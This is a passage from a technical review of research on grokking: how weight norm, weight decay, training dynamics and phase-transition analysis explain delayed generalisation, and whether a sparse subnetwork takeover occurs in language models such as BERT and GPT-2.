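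The norm control is also weak because it matched the norms only at the start. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found that one-off changes to the norm have little lasting effect. A single rescaling after memorisation changed the time to grok by no more than about 15%. Rescaling all the weights after every update to hold the total norm fixed had a much larger effect. On addition modulo 59, networks held at 85% of the norm at which they normally grokked took a median of 1,492 steps to grok, while those held at 115% took 13,426. Networks grokked at every norm tested, so a fall in total norm is not necessary for grokking, though a high norm slows it down.

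This held only partly on sparse parity. Stronger weight decay again lowered the norm at which networks grokked, and a fourfold change in learning rate moved that norm by only about 3%. But the norm also depended on the amount of training data, and holding the norm high delayed grokking only as much as weaker weight decay would have. The experiment fixed the total norm but let individual neurons grow or shrink, so it does not test whether the growth of a few neurons causes generalisation. Grokking at a fixed total norm is compatible with an explanation in which norm shifts between neurons.

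### Grokking without weight decay

Networks can grok without weight decay, as one did in Power and colleagues' million-update run, and this is a problem for every explanation that relies on it. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They trained a two-layer network on a polynomial regression problem with plain gradient descent and no penalty on the weights, and it still grokked.

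In their account, the network starts in a "lazy" regime, where its weights barely move and it behaves like a linear model built on fixed, nearly random features. That is enough to fit the training data but not to generalise. The network generalises once it enters the "rich" regime, where its features adapt to the task. Rescaling the network's output changes how long it stays lazy, and therefore how long generalisation is delayed. The dense subnetwork in the parity experiment could be such a lazy fit, though Merrill and colleagues did not measure how far its weights had moved from their starting values.

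In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) find little evidence against the lazy-regime explanation of the delay, but object that it explains little about what causes networks to generalise afterwards. Weight decay, where it is used, could be part of the cause. They also cite experiments by Golechha in which networks grokked under a negative penalty that pushed their weights to grow, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that requires the weight norm to fall.

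Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete because grokking can happen without weight decay, but they don't accept that this makes it wrong. They speculate that gradient descent has an effect similar to weight decay's, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of the two effects. This would explain why grokking slows down as weight decay weakens but does not always disappear.

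A plausible mechanism for the cross-entropy loss common in classification is that the loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps moving slowly toward solutions with a large margin for their norm, which are efficient in Varma's sense. This mechanism doesn't extend to the squared error in Kumar's regression problem. It also can't explain the parity runs, because the gradient of the hinge loss is exactly zero once all examples are outside the margin. Without weight decay, a parity network that reached that point before generalising would stop changing.

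Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, show that other penalties can replace weight decay. Their networks grokked addition modulo 97 with a penalty on the weights' absolute values, and with one that favours low-rank weight matrices, whose rows are combinations of a few patterns. They prove that, under certain conditions, the weights first fit the training data while staying close to their starting values, then drift toward whatever the penalty favours. The duration of this drift is inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the penalty's strength. The drift improves test accuracy only if the penalty favours a solution that generalises.

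In the runs with the absolute-value penalty, the ordinary weight norm rose even as the networks generalised. A falling norm is therefore a by-product of one kind of penalty, and "efficiency" has to be defined relative to the penalty in use.

Notsawo and colleagues also studied a linear problem in which the true solution has only a few non-zero entries. A one-layer model did not find that solution with weight decay alone, but it did, after a delay, with an absolute-value penalty. Deeper linear models found it without any explicit penalty. The parity network partly resembles both successful cases, because it has two layers and weight decay on those layers acts as an absolute-value penalty on the strength of each neuron.

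## Whether the change is a phase transition, and whether it occurs in language models

Merrill and colleagues call the takeover a "phase transition" and speculate that something similar could explain abilities that appear suddenly in large language models. In the loose sense, a phase transition is any abrupt change during training, and the parity runs clearly show one. In the strict sense, which comes from physics, an average property of a system, such as the density of water, jumps or becomes infinitely steep as a control such as temperature changes. This happens only in the limit of an infinitely large system. In a finite system the property changes smoothly, and the change gets steeper as the system grows. A steep curve at a single size could therefore belong to a phase transition or to a crossover, a change that stays smooth however large the system becomes.

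### Gradual change behind an abrupt curve

A jump in accuracy is also poor evidence that the network itself changes abruptly. In the main experiments of *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, networks learned parity from a stream of fresh examples, so they had no fixed training set to memorise. Their accuracy still stayed near chance for a long time and then jumped. But the largest change in any single weight since the start of training grew steadily while loss and accuracy were flat.

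They also found evidence that a network doesn't find the answer by luck. A random search sometimes succeeds almost immediately, but none of their million training runs finished much earlier than usual. How long a run took depended mainly on its starting weights, not on which random examples it received.

A simplified network that they analysed shows how steady growth can produce a plateau. It multiplies k weighted sums, each covering its own share of the bits, with one relevant bit in each share. The learning signal for a relevant weight is the product of the relevant weights in the other sums. If k is 3 and all weights start at 1, each relevant weight w grows at a rate of w². This gives w = 1/(1 − t), where t = 1 is the moment at which w would become infinite. The irrelevant weights stay at 1. If each sum covers 100 bits, the 99 irrelevant ones add a random total of around ±10, which drowns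 out the relevant bit until w reaches a similar size:

| Time elapsed (t) | Weight on each relevant bit | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 53% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 94% |
| 0.97 | 33 | over 99% |

Barak and colleagues prove that, for k of 3 or more, this network has an error of at least 49% for a share of training time that approaches 100% as the number of bits grows. Its accuracy, plotted against the share of training time elapsed, approaches a vertical step, even though every weight changes smoothly for any number of bits. Gradual change inside a network therefore doesn't rule out a phase transition in the strict sense.

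Pearce and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network that memorised its training data first. As it grokked three-bit parity, most of its weights moved smoothly from the memorising solution to the generalising one. Test accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the last weights connected to the irrelevant digits. Just before that, the training loss rose slightly because the shrinking weights fit the data less closely. Merrill and colleagues instead emphasise the growth of a few neurons, but the two descriptions are compatible because accuracy depends on the size of the useful signal relative to the noise.

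### A first-order transition or a slow relaxation

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) make the main theoretical case for a strict transition. In a first-order transition, two distinct states compete and the favoured state switches abruptly, as when water boils. They studied two-layer networks on modular addition and on a polynomial that depends on one hidden direction in the input. They trained the polynomial networks with weight decay and added noise until the distribution of weights settled.

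On the polynomial task, they measured each neuron's overlap with the hidden direction, Φ. In their theory, the probability of a given overlap is proportional to

exp(−d · S(Φ)),

where d is the number of inputs and S is a function that does not grow with d. Suppose S has two low points, one at zero overlap and one near full overlap, and that they differ by 0.01. With 100 inputs, the less favoured state is still about 37% as likely as the other. With 1,000 inputs, it is about 0.005% as likely. A tiny change in S can then move neurons from one state to the other, which is why the transition sharpens with size.

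Rubin and colleagues tested this with groups of 200 networks, starting at 700 neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 training examples, then enlarging all three together. As the networks grew, a sharp change developed at a noise variance of about 0.18. Below that value, the networks began to learn the cubic part of the polynomial. Some neurons aligned with the hidden direction while others remained unspecialised. Rubin and colleagues compare the specialised neurons to droplets forming in vapour.

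This resembles the parity network, in which a minority of neurons takes over. But the theory describes which state the network is in once training has settled, not how long the switch takes. The main calculation also replaces the training set with an average over all possible inputs, which removes the gap between training and test performance. According to an appendix, neurons still specialise when the data are finite and the gap is present.

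Other physical explanations do address the delay. *How to explain grokking* (2024) attributes it to an entropy barrier, a narrow region that the network has to cross to get from memorising to generalising. Entropy here is the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that produce a given behaviour. Adding data shrinks the volume of memorising solutions, which lowers the barrier and speeds up generalisation.

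Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked for such a barrier and found none. They estimated the volume of weight settings for each combination of training loss and test accuracy in a one-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 67. Their sampling method records which combinations it has visited and pushes the weights toward the others, so it eventually covers rare combinations as well as common ones. On the tasks where the network grokked, the volume did not shrink between memorisation and generalisation. Generalising solutions also took up more volume than the memorising solutions that ordinary training found first.

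They compare memorisation to a liquid that cools too quickly and becomes glass, and grokking to the slow relaxation that follows. In a follow-up, *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far the weights moved over windows of 20 epochs. The distance fell roughly a hundredfold as the network memorised its data, and kept falling afterwards. Whenever training became stuck in this way, they randomly swapped about 1% of the weights within each layer, which substantially shortened the delay before the network generalised.

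The missing barrier is evidence against a first-order transition in that transformer, but it does not refute Rubin and colleagues, who studied a different network and measured the overlap of single neurons with the target rather than the test accuracy of the whole network. Zhang and colleagues also used only one modulus, so they could not see whether a barrier would appear as the task grew. They regard their results as consistent with a shift from a dense to a sparse subnetwork, but their entropy measurement does not identify which neurons determine a prediction, so it is little direct evidence for that shift.

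### Testing for a transition across sizes

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test this most directly in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They point out that a steep curve at one system size cannot establish a phase transition, so they use finite-size scaling, a procedure from physics. This procedure needs a measure of system size, a control parameter to vary, and an order parameter, which is a quantity that distinguishes the two states.

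They used the modulus p in modular addition as the size and kept the transformer fixed. The control was the fraction of the addition table used for training. The order parameter m was the ratio of the variance along the five strongest directions in the network's hidden representations of held-out examples to the variance along all the others. This ratio is large when a few patterns dominate the representation. The first round covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions, with 50 runs of each combination, for a total of 6,500. A second round added 3,300 runs close to the suspected threshold, with primes up to 397.

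They then applied several tests, any of which could have counted against a transition:

- **Sharpening.** The change in m should become steeper as p grows, and it did.
- **A common threshold.** They calculated U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²), where the angle brackets are averages over runs. At a true transition, curves of U for different sizes should cross at about the same training fraction. They crossed near 0.39 in the first round and 0.42 in the second, where the crossings were also closer together.
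- **Growing fluctuations.** Differences between runs should peak at the threshold, and the peak should keep growing with p. In a crossover it would level off. A curve that keeps growing fitted the peaks much better than one that levels off, by 16.8 points on a standard scale for comparing models (AIC), where a difference of ten is already strong evidence.

The results support a phase transition in the strict sense, but they do not settle whether it is first-order. At the two largest primes, U fell below zero near the threshold, which hints at a first-order transition. However, a first-order transition should also have split the runs into two separate groups, and the runs did not split this way.

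Bi and colleagues tested only one levelling-off curve, and their second round included only six primes. Their runs stopped after at most 40,000 steps, so the threshold may partly reflect which networks had time to grok. They also varied the amount of data, so their result concerns how abruptly the outcome changes as data are added, whereas the parity curves show how abruptly a single network changes during training.

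To make a similar case for parity, Merrill and colleagues would have needed to vary the number of input bits. They used 40 throughout, even in their runs with four hidden bits. A suitable experiment might use 20, 40, 80 and 160 bits with three hidden bits each time, and increase the training set roughly with the square of the number of bits, as the estimates in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* suggest. The order parameter could be the fraction of total weight on the relevant bits, or the fraction of neurons in the active subnetwork. With many runs at each size, the experimenters could check whether the change takes up a smaller share of training time as the number of bits grows, which five runs at one size cannot show.

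*Grokking in the Ising Model* has the same limitation. Hutchison and Yevick trained networks to sort 8 × 8 grids of magnetic spins into four energy classes. They credit Merrill and colleagues with first reporting the kind of sparsification they saw. The gap between the two highest predicted probabilities narrowed as the network grokked, and they liken this narrowing to the peak in heat capacity at a physical phase transition. But they used only one grid size, and they call the link to phase transitions a "heuristic analogy".

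### The suggested link to emergent abilities

Merrill and colleagues propose grokking as a "controlled test bed" for emergent abilities in language models. Small models score at chance on tests of these abilities, while models above some critical size do increasingly well. The comparison is loose because emergence in this sense appears across separate models of different sizes, while grokking happens within one model over time.

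"A Tale of Two Circuits" offers two pieces of preliminary evidence that a similar change may occur in language models. In 2021, Merrill and other co-authors found that the weights of T5, a Google language model, grew steadily during training. In 2022, Dettmers and co-authors found that a small set of unusually large weights has an outsized influence on the predictions of pretrained language models. The second finding shows that a few components can dominate a language model, as they do in the network trained on parity. Neither finding shows a sparse subnetwork replacing a dense one, or links such a change to a new ability.

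### A test on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, tested the idea directly on language models. They worked mainly with BERT, a small model that Google released in 2018, and fine-tuned it on the MNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence implies another. A model can do well on MNLI with the crude rule of answering yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words. A second dataset, HANS, contains examples where this rule fails. For instance, "The doctor advised the president" does not imply "The president advised the doctor".

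BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples levelled off early in fine-tuning, while its accuracy on the adversarial examples rose much later. Because this looks like grokking, Bhaskar and colleagues took two predictions from the parity paper. The model should contain separate subnetworks for the crude rule and the better solution, and its effective size should shrink as it generalises. Effective size here is the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the full model's.

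To find subnetworks, the researchers removed attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between words, and replaced each removed head's output with its average. They trained a mask to choose which heads to keep so that the remaining model reproduced the full model's predictions. They repeated this with 12 random seeds, removing either 50% or 70% of the heads.

Neither prediction held. Nine of BERT's 144 heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that did not generalise at all. If heads were chosen at random, far fewer than one would be expected to appear in all 12 of the smaller subnetworks. The same nine were present just before the model began to generalise. Effective size stayed roughly flat on ordinary examples and rose steeply on adversarial ones as the model learned to handle them.

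Bhaskar and colleagues call these nine heads the heuristic core. Four of them attend to words that appear in both sentences, which the word-overlap rule relies on. Removing three of the core's heads cut accuracy on the examples with swapped subject and object from 86.7% to 3.6%, while accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%. A model that always followed the word-overlap rule would get every swapped example wrong, so the damaged model had almost entirely returned to that rule. If the core were competing with a better solution, removing some of its heads should have helped, or at least done no harm, so the heads that handle harder sentences evidently build on the core.

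The results were similar for RoBERTa and GPT-2, and for a paraphrase task, although BERT reached only 14.8% on that task's adversarial examples. In GPT-2, accuracy on the easier HANS examples fell slightly late in training, which the paper does not explain.

This is good evidence against a takeover among attention heads in these models, but several differences limit what it implies for the parity result:

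- **Pretraining.** The parity network started from random weights. BERT had already learned from a large body of text, and the authors suspect that the core heads detected repeated words before fine-tuning began.
- **The early solution.** Before grokking, the parity network was right only on its training examples. BERT's early solution worked on new examples of the ordinary kind, so a later solution had something useful to build on.
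- **The components.** Merrill and colleagues removed single neurons. Bhaskar and colleagues could remove only whole heads or whole feed-forward layers, and their method never removed a feed-forward layer. Competition between neurons within those layers would not have shown up.
- **The measure of size.** Before BERT generalises, a small subnetwork that follows the crude rule can match its poor score on the adversarial examples. Afterwards, a subnetwork has to solve those examples too. Some growth in effective size was therefore likely from the way they defined it.

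The last point weakens the result on effective size, but not the evidence from the shared heads or from removing them. Bhaskar and colleagues also caution that models with seven billion or more parameters might generalise differently. The models they tested are far smaller and, by late 2026, several generations old.

### Later work on language models

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, also found continuity rather than the replacement expected from a takeover. They trained transformers with weights shared across layers on 40,000 invented facts and tested whether the models could combine two facts. For example, answering "When was Barack's wife born?" requires identifying Michelle and then looking up her birth year. For a small share of the facts, the training data included no such combined questions.

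The model fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to identify the correct middle person for the held-out facts, but its final answers became reliable only after about a million steps. When He and colleagues added combined questions that used those facts in both positions, the model answered reliably within 300,000 steps and followed the same reasoning path. They conclude that grokking extends an existing path to more facts rather than creating a new one.

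In another version of the training data, accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but the model did not reach its answers by identifying the middle person. We therefore cannot tell from delayed generalisation alone which mechanism a network has learned. He and colleagues tracked the intermediate answers and not the neurons that produced them, so they could have missed two networks following the same path with different subnetworks. They also trained their models only on synthetic facts, and they do not claim that the results carry over to standard transformers.

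No published study appears to have tested for the takeover in a larger language model. To test for it directly, researchers could prune copies of the model saved before, during and after a sudden gain in ability, and check whether a few components come to determine its answers.

The closest studies address related questions. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) trained language models on an artificial language and then on natural language. The attention heads that mattered for the artificial language still mattered after the natural-language training, which again suggests reuse. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) examined models with up to about a billion parameters and found that roughly 10 million parameters were enough to imitate predictions based only on the previous word. Fairly large models can therefore contain small subnetworks with a definite function, but this one performs a very simple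 task, and the study does not show it displacing another subnetwork.

*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) studies fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from automatic checks of its answers. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, training a random 1% of the weights nearly always worked as well as training all of them, and the successful subsets hardly overlapped. This is evidence against a single privileged subnetwork for this kind of training. The results do not show how many weights determine the model's answers, because the other 99% still contribute to every prediction.
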